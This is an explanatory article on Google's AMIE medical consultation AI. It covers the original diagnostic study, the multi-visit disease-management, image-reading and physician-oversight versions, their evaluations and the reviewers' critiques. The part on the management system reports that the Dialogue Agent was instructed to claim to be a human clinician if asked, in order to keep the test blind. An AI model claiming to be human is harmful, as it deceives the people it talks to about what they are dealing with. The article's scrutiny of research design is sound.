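# AMIE after diagnosis: Alan Karthikesalingam and colleagues on disease management, medical images and physician oversight

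## What AMIE is and how it is tested

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a Google research system that holds medical consultations, mostly by text chat. It runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. A patient types a complaint, and AMIE asks questions and uses the answers to list likely conditions and, in most versions, to plan tests and treatment. Google introduced it in 2024, and Schaekermann (2026), in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*, still called it a research system in June 2026. The first version handled a single typed conversation that ended in a diagnosis. Three papers from 2025 extended it to care over several visits, to medical images and documents, and to consultations in which a physician approves all advice before the patient receives it.

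Alan Karthikesalingam helped to lead all of this work. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's page on him describes him as a surgeon-scientist and gives his present post as Principal Scientist and Director at Google DeepMind. According to an older Harvard Chan biography, he studied medicine at Cambridge, took a doctorate in vascular surgery and joined DeepMind's health research team in 2017. His Google Research staff profile lists him as a founder and leader of AMIE and of Med-PaLM, an earlier family of medical question-answering models. On each of the three 2025 papers he shares a senior credit, "equal leadership", with one colleague: Mike Schaekermann on treatment over several visits, Ryutaro Tanno on images, and David Stutz on physician oversight. The papers' conclusions are the joint work of between 20 and 36 authors.

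### How the first version learned to consult

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) described the original AMIE in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, work that Karthikesalingam and Vivek Natarajan jointly supervised. The team started from PaLM 2, a general language model from Google, and trained it further on medical exam questions, summaries of hospital notes and 98,919 transcripts of real clinic visits in the United States. The transcripts covered only a small part of the range of diseases and were full of interruptions, slang and half-finished sentences.

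The team had AMIE generate practice conversations with itself. One copy played a patient with a written case history, another played the doctor, and a third decided when the conversation had ended. A fourth copy, which had the correct diagnosis, criticised the doctor's performance. The doctor copy then used the criticism to redo the consultation from the start. After two such repeats, the team used the improved conversations in the next round of training. Each round produced 11,686 dialogues about 5,230 conditions. In *Google's Efforts to Build Patient-Facing AI* (2025), an episode of the medical podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds, Karthikesalingam and his colleague Anil Palepu explained that the synthetic conversations had proved more useful for training than the noisy real ones.

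Before every reply in a live consultation, the original AMIE summarises what the patient has reported, updates its list of possible conditions and notes what information is missing. It then drafts a response, usually with a further question, or with advice to go to an emergency room if the case looks urgent. Finally, it revises the draft to fix factual errors, repetition and lack of empathy.

### The test

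Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with doctors by adapting the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), which medical schools and licensing bodies use to examine clinicians. In an ordinary OSCE, the candidate interviews a trained actor playing a patient, and an examiner marks the interview against set criteria. Google's version takes place online, and AMIE is one of the candidates.

The test begins with a written scenario. Two organisations that run such examinations, one in Canada and one in India, prepared most of the 159 scenarios in the first study, and 14 came from published British exam samples. Each scenario has a correct diagnosis, a set of acceptable alternatives, and notes on what a good clinician would do. For example, the notes for a British scenario about a patient who coughs up blood list a chest X-ray, a CT scan, a bronchoscopy and a breathing test as the appropriate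 investigations.

An actor then plays the scenario twice in a chat window, once with AMIE and once with a primary care physician (PCP), in random order and for up to 20 minutes each time. The actors in the first study were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners. Nobody told the actors which conversation was with AMIE, and both AMIE and the 20 physicians were told not to reveal whether they were human.

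After the consultation, the actor fills in a questionnaire rating the experience. AMIE and the physician each fill in one too, giving a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) and the tests, treatment and follow-up they would recommend. Finally, specialists in the relevant field read the transcript and the written answers alongside the scenario's answer key, without knowing whether AMIE or the physician is being judged. In the first study, three specialists from a pool of 33 judged each consultation.

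All three later studies modify this basic design. The disease-management study extends each scenario over three visits, the image study lets the actor upload pictures, and the oversight study adds a second group of clinicians and a supervising physician. The oversight study also uses PCPs instead of specialists as the final raters.

The studies repeatedly use two British rating forms. PACES, the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills, is the Royal College of Physicians' scheme for examining doctors, and the studies borrow its questions on how well a candidate takes a history and handles a patient's concerns. The GMCPQ, the General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire, collects patients' opinions of a doctor, on matters such as politeness and listening, for the periodic renewal of the doctor's licence.

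Diagnosis is scored by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct condition appears among the first k entries of the differential diagnosis. If the correct condition is first in 50 of 100 cases and second or third in another 20, top-1 accuracy is 50% and top-3 accuracy is 70%. A longer list has more chances to include the correct condition. In the first study, the physicians listed 5.36 conditions on average while AMIE always listed ten, so top-10 accuracy partly reflects the length of the lists. Top-1 and top-3 accuracy do not, since every physician listed at least three conditions. The specialists also counted a diagnosis as correct if it was closely related to the true one.

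Because specialists' time is expensive, the teams also use auto-raters, language models that grade a diagnosis or a conversation against the known answer. Auto-raters can compare many versions of a system quickly, but a model may miss errors that it would make itself. The image study, *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025), used Gemini 2.0 Flash both to run AMIE and to grade it, and the team found good agreement between those grades and expert judgements. In the first study, the auto-rater's results followed the general pattern of the specialists' ratings but were less favourable to AMIE. AMIE's lead was statistically significant at every k from 1 to 10 in the specialists' ratings, but only from k = 4 upwards in the auto-rater's.

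### What the first study found

Overall, AMIE's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. The advantage was clear in respiratory and internal medicine, appeared only for longer lists in neurology, and was not statistically significant in cardiology, gastroenterology or the combined group of obstetrics, gynaecology and urology. Some of these groups had as few as 15 scenarios, and Tu and colleagues did not design the study to compare them.

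To find the source of AMIE's advantage, the researchers also had it write differential diagnoses from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. The auto-rater rated these lists about as accurate as the ones AMIE drew from its own consultations, and rated both sets more accurate than the physicians' own lists. AMIE was thus about as good as the physicians at getting information from patients, and better at interpreting it.

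Specialists scored AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 criteria, and patient actors did so on 25 of 26. (In 2024, Karthikesalingam and Natarajan gave an earlier combined count of 52 of 58.) These ratings are not independent, because a few people scored many related qualities of the same conversation, and most of the criteria concern communication and empathy. AMIE also wrote much longer replies than the physicians did. Tu and colleagues suggest that length and tidy structure may have given an impression of greater care. They may also have weakened the blinding, since a reader familiar with chatbots could recognise the style. The specialists found no significant difference on two criteria, both related to safety: whether AMIE or the physician recommended escalation to in-person or video care appropriately, and whether they avoided making things up.

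### Three gaps and three successors

The first AMIE stopped at diagnosis, but much of medical care comes afterward. A patient with heart failure or asthma comes back, reports how the treatment is going, and needs the plan adjusted accordingly. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for this ongoing care that consults clinical guidelines and remembers earlier visits. The first AMIE was also limited to text, and a rash or a heart tracing is hard to describe in words. Saab and colleagues built a version that can ask for such images and interpret them.

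The remaining gap concerned responsibility, because the original AMIE told patients directly what might be wrong and what to do, which in practice the law reserves for licensed professionals. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* with g-AMIE, or guardrailed AMIE, which interviews the patient but leaves the diagnosis and advice to a physician who reviews the case afterwards.

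| System | Task | Preprint | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AMIE | Diagnosis in one text consultation | 2024 | *Nature*, April 2025 |
| Disease-management AMIE | Tests and treatment over several visits | March 2025 | *Nature*, June 2026 |
| Multimodal AMIE | Skin photos, ECGs and documents | May 2025 | *Nature Medicine*, May 2026 |
| g-AMIE | Interview only, with physician review | July 2025 | – |

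Journal publication took a year or more, so the 2026 articles describe older technology. Nature Asia (2026) dates the disease-management article to 17 June 2026. The article, by Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, covers the same 100 scenarios and 21 physicians as the March 2025 preprint, which listed Palepu first. The conversational part of the system ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024.

### Limits common to all the studies

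The scores measure how well a candidate conducts a consultation and how sound its written judgements look to other doctors. They don't measure whether patients would live longer or feel better, because the patients are actors with no disease for a drug to cure or make worse.

The cases are also constructed, each around an answer fixed in advance. In the first study, only ten of the 159 scenarios were meant to describe a patient with no new cause for concern, too few to show a reliable difference between AMIE and the physicians. Tu and colleagues point out that most assessment in primary care is ruling disease out. Suspecting illness too readily would barely lower a system's score in such a test, but could cause much needless worry and testing in a clinic.

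Text chat puts the physicians at a disadvantage of unknown size. Doctors are used to seeing or hearing their patients, and when they write to them it is usually about a prescription or a test result. The physicians in the first study had two practice sessions, while AMIE had trained on thousands of typed consultations. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison "likely underestimates clinicians' capabilities". A result in AMIE's favour is good evidence about typed consultations, but much weaker evidence about what the same doctors would do in their own consulting rooms.

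Google paid for the research and built the systems, and every author of the original study worked for its parent company, Alphabet. Blinded outside raters offer some protection against biased scoring, but Google still designed the tests, including the scenarios, the criteria and the conditions under which the doctors worked. Google says it has not released the original model because unsupervised medical use would be unsafe. The journal's reviewers could try the system, but other researchers cannot repeat the study with it.

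### Karthikesalingam on the way into the clinic

Karthikesalingam has written posts on Google's research blog, each with one colleague, about how a system should move from such simulations to real patients. *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation* (Karthikesalingam and Natarajan, 2024) described the first results as coming from "limited simulations" and announced a study with consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They wrote that AMIE "requires careful and continual oversight". They modeled this oversight on medical training, in which a junior clinician may talk to consenting patients while a senior doctor supervises closely. A doctor would supervise AMIE in the same way and be able to step in at any time.

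The hospital study was complete by March 2026. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) called it their first step beyond "synthetic scenarios" and argued for "a safety-centric, evidence-based approach". They said that a study without a comparison group could not support numerical claims about benefit, and that larger, controlled studies would come next. They described live supervision as one way to protect patients and said they had explored another, the g-AMIE arrangement of review after the conversation.

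Judging from these posts, he favours starting with simulation, then running a small study under a doctor's supervision, then controlled trials. Neither post specifies how well AMIE must perform before a doctor could safely stop watching every conversation. He has not promised quick progress. In a Royal Television Society discussion in 2020, well before AMIE, he said he hoped technology would let doctors intervene before people fall ill, but conceded that this "may take a long time".

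## Planning treatment over several visits

An examiner can check a diagnosis against an answer key, but a management plan is harder to grade because two good doctors may reasonably treat the same patient differently. One may start a drug today while another waits two weeks and repeats a blood test, depending on the patient's wishes and other illnesses and on what the local clinic can offer. Palepu and colleagues give this difficulty as the main reason researchers have studied management much less than diagnosis.

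To give specialists a standard for scoring plans, the team based its cases on clinical guidelines, in which expert bodies set out how to investigate and treat a condition. Each scenario uses two relevant guidelines, one from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and one from BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for clinicians, and has a reference plan for each visit that follows them. Specialists still had to judge whether a plan was appropriate, but they could also judge whether it followed the guidelines and was precise enough to act on. A precise plan names the drug, dose, route and duration instead of just saying "prescribe an antibiotic".

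### One case through the system

The supplement to the *Nature* article, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, includes a plan for Gurmeet, a fictional patient whose headaches, sweating and high blood pressure are caused by a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour that releases adrenaline-like hormones. The condition belongs to a set of 20 scenarios the team used for tuning, separate from the 100 in the final test.

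The system divides the work between two agents, each a Gemini language model with its own instructions. The Dialogue Agent talks to the patient. It runs on a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that the team trained further on simulated consultations, including some that span several visits. When Gurmeet sends a message, the agent plans, drafts and edits its reply within a few seconds, using much the same process as the original AMIE. Under its editing instructions, it must say it is a human clinician if anyone asks, presumably to keep the test blind.

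The system updates three records between messages: a summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis and the current management plan. It keeps them for the second and third visits, so the agent can discuss a test result in light of what Gurmeet said weeks earlier in the story.

The Mx Agent ("Mx" is medical shorthand for management) writes the plan and never talks to the patient. It has a library of 627 guidelines, 527 from NICE and 100 from BMJ Best Practice. They total 10.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, which is about five times what Gemini 1.5 could take in at once. The agent therefore writes up to five search queries about the case and compares them with the title and a short abstract of each guideline. It loads the best matches in full, up to 256,000 tokens, or about six guidelines on average. While the search runs, it writes four draft plans without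 consulting any guidelines. Finally, it reads the guidelines it loaded and merges the drafts into one plan.

Software constrains the format of the output so that the model must analyse the patient, then set objectives, then list actions with their citations. This ensures that each citation has a valid form, but not that the guideline supports the advice. The team gave *Nature*'s referees two complete sample cases, and its notes on one acknowledged that AMIE's plan contained items that the cited guidelines did not support.

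Gurmeet's plan has 14 items, ten of them with citations. Under the plan, the clinician asks about further symptoms of the tumour, measures Gurmeet's blood pressure in both arms, and orders a heart tracing, general blood tests, and blood and urine tests for the tumour's hormones. If the hormone tests suggest a tumour, a scan follows. In the meantime, Gurmeet should cut down on salt, take paracetamol for the headaches and come back in one to two weeks. If the tests confirm the tumour, the clinician refers him to an endocrinologist and a surgeon.

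One referee, a physician, noticed that the plan omitted genetic testing and did not consider whether Gurmeet's blood pressure was already an emergency. The referee also thought the case was contrived, since this disease seldom presents so obviously. Palepu and colleagues conceded both omissions in the peer review file that *Nature* published. They said they had given plenty of clues early on to test whether AMIE would recognise a rare diagnosis that a doctor must not miss.

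The team wanted a plan within about a minute, but a full run takes about 80 seconds. During a run, the Dialogue Agent continues the conversation using the most recent plan, which may be a few messages out of date. After the visit, the Mx Agent writes a final plan from the whole transcript.

To help choose this design, the team used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare AMIE's plans with reference plans written by clinicians. It rated AMIE's plan better 82% of the time when the agent used simple step-by-step reasoning without guidelines, and 94% of the time with the final design. The team acknowledges that language models tend to favour machine-written text. The 94% is therefore poor evidence that AMIE plans better than clinicians, though the rise from 82% is better evidence that the drafts and guidelines helped.

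### The three-visit study

The test used 50 conditions, from asthma to Parkinson's disease, with two scenarios for each. One was harder because the patient gave inconsistent information, had several illnesses at once, or both. In each scenario, an actor played the patient for three visits with AMIE and three with one of 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India. The visits were usually about two days apart, though weeks or months might have passed in the scenario. The physicians could take notes, reread the earlier transcripts and search the same 627 guidelines as AMIE, with no time limit after each consultation.

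In the preprint, ten specialists rated the plans, one for each case. They found AMIE's treatments precise enough in 94% of cases at the first visit, against 67% for the physicians, and in line with guidelines in 89% against 75%. They rated the whole plan appropriate in 88% against 74%, with no significant difference at the later visits. When a referee asked how well the raters agreed, the team collected three ratings per case from a pool of 30 specialists and took the median. The revised results are more favourable to AMIE:

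| Plans rated favourably (AMIE / physicians) | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overall | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Free of significant error | 96% / 90% (ns) | 96% / 91% (ns) | 98% / 89% |
| Recommends appropriate treatments | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |
| Treatments follow guidelines | 91% / 78% | 93% / 75% | 97% / 79% |
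| Avoids inappropriate investigations | 91% / 82% (ns) | 91% / 86% (ns) | 88% / 90% (ns) |
| Selects applicable guidelines | 91% / 87% (ns) | 92% / 94% (ns) | 91% / 92% (ns) |

Here "ns" means "not statistically significant". The full analysis compared AMIE with the physicians on 15 criteria at each of three visits, for a total of 45 comparisons. AMIE did significantly better in 26 of them and the physicians in none.

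The gaps between AMIE and the physicians are widest in the precision of treatments, but these gaps are hard to interpret. The physicians typed their plans by hand after every visit, and a doctor who writes only a drug's name may still know the dose. In a clinic, the electronic ordering system often fills in a standard dose. Terse writing less easily explains AMIE's lead in overall appropriateness, although the same specialists gave both ratings and may have rated some plans higher because they were detailed.

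The three specialists agreed closely on whether AMIE had done at least as well as the physician. Agreement was rather easy to reach because ties counted as a yes, which made the answer yes in most cases. It is therefore weak evidence that the specialists also agreed on the size of AMIE's lead.

The team also wrote a rating form, Management Reasoning Empirical Key Features (MXEKF), to grade the reasoning behind the plans. It covers ten features that earlier research identified in doctors' management decisions, such as weighing several defensible options, sharing decisions with the patient, adjusting the plan over time and explaining the likely course of the disease. Specialists rated all ten at each visit and patient actors rated seven, which gives 51 sets of comparisons. In the preprint, the median result was a tie in 50% of cases, a preference for AMIE in 42% and for the physician in 8%.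 Nobody outside the project has validated the form, and the team calls it a pilot.

### Two statistical checks

The preprint reports that AMIE gave appropriate follow-up advice at the first visit in 100% of cases and the physicians in 98%, with a p-value below 0.001. A short calculation shows that this p-value is impossible.

The team used the McNemar test, which compares paired yes-or-no results. Each scenario has one rating for AMIE and one for the physician. Pairs with the same rating on both sides do not show who is better, so the test uses only the discordant pairs, in which one side did well and the other did not. If AMIE and the physicians were equally good, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. With 100 pairs and scores of 100% and 98%, there are two discordant pairs, both in AMIE's favour. The chance that two tosses land the same way is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. In the preprint,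 the team also adjusted the p-values for the large number of tests, which can only raise them.

A referee queried this figure, and Palepu and colleagues traced it to a programming error that occurred when AMIE had no unfavourable ratings. The error affected five of the 45 tests in the revised analysis. Their reply lists the faulty p-values next to the underlying counts. For follow-up advice at the second visit, both sides did well in 97 cases and only AMIE did well in three. The correct p-value is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. The program had returned 1.26 × 10⁻²⁹, which is 2 × (1/2)⁹⁷, so it had treated the 97 agreements as wins for one side. After the correction, three of the five results were still significant and two were not. The main findings on appropriateness and precision in the table above did not depend on the error.

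The other problem is that the preprint calls AMIE's plans "non-inferior". To make this claim in a clinical trial, researchers first set a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept, and then show that the true shortfall is unlikely to exceed it. Neither the preprint nor the peer review file gives a margin. The McNemar test is designed to detect a difference, so a non-significant result does not establish that two groups are about equal.

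This hardly matters for overall appropriateness, because AMIE scored significantly higher at every visit in the revised results. It matters more where the scores were close, as they were on avoiding inappropriate investigations at the third visit. Only AMIE did well in seven cases, and only the physician did in nine. A standard 95% confidence interval from those counts runs from about ten percentage points worse for AMIE to six points better, which would fail a five-point margin. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* more carefully described AMIE's performance in the study as a whole as "comparable to, and in some cases better than" that of the physicians.

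### The comparison doctors and the referee's own trial

The physician referee's most serious objection was to the performance of the doctors AMIE was compared with. In one of the two sample cases, about rheumatoid arthritis, the doctor jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. The referee showed the transcript to other physicians, who also worried about using it as a baseline. The doctor in the other case behaved much more like a normal physician.

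Palepu and colleagues replied that they had picked the two cases to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides, and that doctors vary in real practice too. They agreed to publish all 120 scenarios with AMIE's conversations and answers, a 2,483-page file, but not the physicians' conversations, because that would have required a new contract with each doctor. Outsiders can therefore examine AMIE's performance in detail, but can't tell whether the rheumatoid arthritis consultation was an exception. That gap is substantial because AMIE's lead depends as much on the physicians' scores as on its own.

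Another referee asked whether it was fair to judge doctors from India and Canada by British guidelines. The team accepted that the doctors may not have known the guidelines well, but pointed out that they had unlimited time to look things up. However, looking things up in 627 unfamiliar documents doesn't replace years of working with them, and AMIE's design includes a step for searching this same collection. The objection applies mainly to the guideline scores and less to the scores for precision.

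The physician referee also tried AMIE and found it "very slow and clunky". Its many questions seemed more like a medical student's than those of a doctor narrowing down a diagnosis. The team blamed the delays on shared research servers and noted that both actors and specialists had preferred AMIE's conversations under blind conditions. However, specialists reading a finished transcript do not have to wait for replies, and they may consider the questioning thorough when a person in the conversation would find it tedious.

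The same referee found an error in AMIE's intermediate reasoning about a patient taking the antidepressant escitalopram. AMIE had noted that it should warn the patient about symptoms of heart attack and stroke, which were not relevant, but the final plan left out the warning. When asked how often such errors occur and how often they lead to a wrong answer, the team said that specialists would have to read more than 1,200 long reasoning records, which was beyond the scope of the study.

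### The medication test

For a more objective measure, the team wrote RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. Half come from American drug labels and half from the British National Formulary, the standard British reference on prescribing. One question describes a 68-year-old woman with a rash, swelling and low blood pressure after a bee sting, and asks for the right dose and route of an antihistamine. AMIE and a group of primary care physicians answered every question first without references and then with them.

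With references, AMIE scored 65.3% across all 600 questions and the physicians scored 57.0%, a significant difference. Pharmacists had rated the difficulty of each question. On the 318 harder ones, AMIE scored 57.9% and the physicians 47.8%, which was also significant. On the 282 easier ones, the scores were 73.8% and 67.4%, which was not significant. AMIE may still have an advantage on easier questions, because a smaller sample makes a difference harder to detect.

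Gemini 1.5 Flash, AMIE's base model, had written the questions, and a referee asked whether this gave AMIE an advantage. The team replied that it had discarded questions the model could answer without a drug label, and that pharmacists had revised the rest and chosen the correct answers without seeing the model's. Both steps help, but the selection also kept only questions that Gemini 1.5 Flash had answered correctly with the label, which favours AMIE in the test with references. The pharmacists' revisions must have removed much of that advantage, since the model later scored only 69.0% on the American questions and 57.9% on the British ones, even with the label.

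### Whether the design outlasts its base model

The version of AMIE in this study differed from the original in its base model, training and two-agent design. A referee asked which of these differences had produced the results, and *Nature*'s editor made answering this a condition of revision. The team responded with two new comparisons.

One evaluation tested newer general-purpose models, released between December 2024 and August 2025, on RxQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Licensing terms did not allow the British questions to be run on other companies' models.

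| | US, no references | US, with references | UK, no references | UK, with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians | 48.3 | 61.3 | 39.3 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.1 | 69.0 | 36.0 | 57.9 |
| AMIE on Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59.0 | 72.0 | 44.3 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1 | 74.7 | 58.4 | 62.2 |
| AMIE on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 76.3 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 70.1 | 76.5 | – | – |
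| OpenAI GPT-5 | 71.7 | 76.3 | – | – |

Without references, AMIE's additions raised scores on the American questions by about 11 points with the 2024 model and about one point with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Also without references, the newer models in the table scored more than ten points higher than AMIE on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Palepu and colleagues called the newer models "largely comparable" to that version of AMIE in a passage drafted for the article, which is roughly true only with references.

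The other comparison reran all 100 scenarios without any people. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patients and graded 12 versions of the AI doctor. According to the *Nature* supplement, the version from the main study produced appropriate management plans in 72% of visits, compared with 78% for unmodified Gemini 1.5 Flash with a simple prompt and 95% for unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash. The extra medical training had improved history-taking and diagnosis but made the plans worse. With the simple prompt, it lowered the share of appropriate plans from 78% to 70%. Adding only the Mx Agent raised the share to 79%, but the full design, which also included the Dialogue Agent's step-by-step reasoning, scored 72%. Unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than the main study's AMIE on 24 of the 25 criteria. However, it was grading its own work, which may have inflated its scores, and the criteria did not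 cover the use of guidelines, the main purpose of the Mx Agent.

The referee who had requested the comparison asked, "Is AMIE already supplanted simply by newer versions of the base LLM?" The team conceded that its results "challenge the strict necessity" of parts of the training and the two-agent design. It now considers the lasting contributions to be the multi-visit test and the demonstration that an AI system could match physicians on it. Cheng-Kuang Wu, a referee who signed his reviews, considered the finding useful in itself because it shows that most of the improvement comes from better base models.

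AMIE's ability to look things up seems more likely to remain useful. In the tests with references, the general models were given the correct drug label and AMIE had to find it, yet AMIE on Gemini 2.5 Pro matched GPT-5 on the American questions. A model's training also cannot include later changes to guidelines, and a clinic could replace the library of British guidelines with its own country's. But the specialists and patient actors judged only the 2024 system, so the study has no human ratings of how a newer model would manage the same patients, with or without AMIE's additions.

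## Using photos, ECGs and documents in the conversation

Multimodal AMIE, the version that reads images, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash without extra medical training. Saab and colleagues tried training the model on simulated consultations and on questions about skin photos, clinical documents and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. The trained model diagnosed ECG cases more accurately, but it improved little on skin photos and documents, and the team saw some of its management plans get worse. They kept the standard model and wrote software to control the consultation.

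### The control loop

The software takes AMIE through three phases: history taking, diagnosis and management, and follow-up questions. In the first, AMIE keeps a profile of the patient's symptoms, past illnesses and medicines, which ends with a ranked list of knowledge gaps. After the opening exchanges it also drafts a differential diagnosis, which the patient doesn't see. The software then uses a separate query to Gemini to check whether AMIE has enough information to go on. If it doesn't, AMIE asks about one of the gaps, adds the answer to the profile and repeats the cycle.

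AMIE can also ask for a photo, an ECG or a lab report. It is instructed to describe what it receives in detail, for example the shape, colour and distribution of a rash, or the rate, rhythm and waveforms of an ECG. It uses this description to choose its next questions and form its provisional diagnosis.

Once AMIE has enough history, it asks a few more questions to test the leading diagnoses. It then presents five to ten conditions, explains the evidence for each (including what the images show), and proposes a plan. In the last phase, it answers the patient's questions. After the chat, it writes up its final diagnoses, plan and image findings, using web search to check the plan against current guidelines.

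Saab and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order may make the system too rigid to go back and revise the plan if a patient mentions an allergy only after hearing it.

### Scabies and an underactive thyroid

In one of the paper's examples, a fictional patient called Masha has intense itching that is worse at night and small red spots in a line. Her husband has started itching too. AMIE provisionally lists scabies, lice and contact dermatitis, and one of the knowledge gaps it identifies is the lack of any picture. It asks for photos of her hands and waist. After Masha sends a photo of her hands, AMIE describes small, raised, red spots in a line and closes that gap. It then asks whether her husband has a similar rash.

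Scabies was first on the list before and after the photo, with the same two alternatives below it, and only AMIE's confidence rose. Masha had already described the line of spots, so the photo mostly confirmed what AMIE had been told.

In a second example, a document changes AMIE's list of likely diagnoses. Harper, who is tired and gaining weight, sends blood results with the first message. Several messages later, AMIE's profile still lists thyroid tests as missing information, even though the results include them. AMIE discusses the results only when Harper asks for an explanation. They show a thyroid-stimulating hormone level of 10.0, against a normal range of 0.4 to 4.0, and low levels of the thyroid's own hormones. AMIE then becomes more confident that Harper has an underactive thyroid, and Hashimoto's thyroiditis, a common cause, replaces depression among its top three diagnoses.

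### The comparison with physicians

The team used the same test format as the first study, with 105 scenarios, 210 consultations and 19 primary care physicians from Canada and India. The preprint reports 25 actors in its abstract but 20 in its methods. Three specialists rated each consultation, with dermatologists judging the skin cases, cardiologists the ECGs and internists the documents.

The skin photos came from SCIN, a collection contributed by internet users in the United States, and the ECGs from PTB-XL, a public set of about 22,000 recordings. Exam organisations created fictional documents. For half of the ECG and document cases, the team photographed a computer screen with a phone to imitate what patients might send. It also chose skin photos and ECGs whose diagnosis was ambiguous, so that a candidate would need both the image and the history.

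The case histories were therefore written to fit images the team had already chosen. Specialists checked that the two matched, but Saab and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that a history reflects what really happened to the person in the picture. These histories support the diagnosis in the answer key, whereas a real patient's account may suggest the wrong one. If an ambiguous image was originally mislabelled, its history would support the wrong label.

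The team wrote a form called Multimodal Understanding and Handling to grade how AMIE and the physicians handled images. Its criteria include whether the doctor referred to the image, requested more when a reasonable clinician would have, identified the important findings and used them in reasoning. AMIE did better than the physicians on 7 of 9 image-handling measures and on 29 of 32 others.

Some of this lead comes from AMIE discussing images with the patient. In a scenario about bumps on a forearm, AMIE described the photos to the patient, while the physician used them in their reasoning without mentioning them. Patients may well want that reassurance, and the actors rated AMIE's explanations of images more highly. But a doctor who doesn't mention a photo may still have read it correctly. The specialists separately rated how accurately each side identified the findings, which is better evidence,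 and they favoured AMIE in all three fields.

AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate overall, according to an auto-rater. When the team split the results by type of material, the difference was significant only for clinical documents, but the groups may have been too small to show a real advantage on ECGs and skin photos. Clinical documents such as lab reports are mostly words and numbers, so the clearest diagnostic gain came on the material most like the text that earlier versions of AMIE handled.

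AMIE and the physicians were both less accurate when specialists considered the images poor, but AMIE's accuracy fell less. Both were also less accurate when they reported something that was not in the image. According to *AMIE gains vision* (Saab and Freyberg, 2025), they made such errors at statistically indistinguishable rates, but the physicians' accuracy fell more when they made them.

Saab and colleagues suggest that AMIE's structured reasoning helps it recover from a misreading. AMIE may instead have relied more on the patient's history, so that a bad image mattered less. The team's main evidence against this is that AMIE and the physicians were both more accurate when they used the image appropriately, and by a similar amount. None of these comparisons was randomised, so poor images and misreadings may have been more common in the harder cases.

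### Testing the loop on simulated patients

To test whether the control loop helped, the team compared AMIE with plain Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had instructions for each type of case but no phases or list of gaps. Both consulted with simulated patients. The cases included a second set of skin photos, PAD-UFES-20, that the study with actors did not use.

| Without loop → with loop | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy | Management plan (out of 5) |
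|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical documents | 89% → 98% | 93% → 98% | 4.48 → 4.57 |
| Skin photos (PAD-UFES-20) | 75% → 84% | 79% → 85% | 4.14 → 4.18 |
| Skin photos (SCIN) | 49% → 54% | 54% → 61% | 3.60 → 3.89 |
| ECGs (PTB-XL) | 20% → 28% | 32% → 44% | 3.60 → 3.64 |

The loop improved accuracy on every set, but even with it AMIE's first diagnosis was wrong in 72% of the ECG cases. This was a hard version of the task because the model saw a picture of the tracing instead of the raw signal and had no list of answers to choose from. But the loop also increased the share of document consultations containing fabricated information from 0% to 4%.

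Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the scenarios, played the patient, ran AMIE and graded it, so the difference between the two versions is again more informative than either score alone. But the simulated patient was instructed to answer truthfully and concisely, which suits a system that works through a list of questions. Real patients forget things, wander off the subject and misunderstand questions.

The grader's judgements of diagnosis are fairly reliable because it had the correct answer to compare against. For the quality of plans and conversations, the team checked its rankings of consultations against a specialist's and found that they agreed about as often as two specialists did. That check used conversations from the original text-only study, so it could not show whether the grader would notice a badly described photo.

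Another test compared Gemini's diagnoses from the images alone with AMIE's diagnoses from images and dialogue. Accuracy was higher with dialogue on all four sets, but that version also had the control loop, so the test does not show that dialogue alone caused the improvement. For the ECG cases, PTB-XL gave the team only each patient's age and sex, so Gemini searched the web and made up symptoms and risk factors to suit the diagnosis. The same model then inferred the condition from those clues during the consultation, which weakens the ECG result. The skin results are more convincing because those collections already contained patient details.

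Saab and Freyberg also reported that when the team replaced the base model with Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept the loop, top-3 accuracy in simulation rose from 59% to 65%, and the score for management plans rose from 0.77 to 0.86 on a scale up to 1. The gain in top-3 accuracy was about as large as the gain from the loop on the skin photos and documents. The test did not include Gemini 2.5 Flash without the loop, so it doesn't show whether a newer model still needs one.

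### From still images to live video

A photo cannot show how a patient walks or whether raising an arm hurts. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) describes a version of AMIE that talks with patients over a video call. Karthikesalingam is not an author, but the team thanks him for his support and feedback.

On a call, a pause of 20 seconds is far more awkward than in a chat. An earlier Google prototype, which completed its reasoning before each reply, took an average of 21.4 seconds in simulated consultations. The new system took 2.6 seconds, because it divides the work among three agents that run at the same time:

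- The Talker speaks with the patient. It replies after a short silence, stops if the patient interrupts, and looks at only the last five seconds of video.
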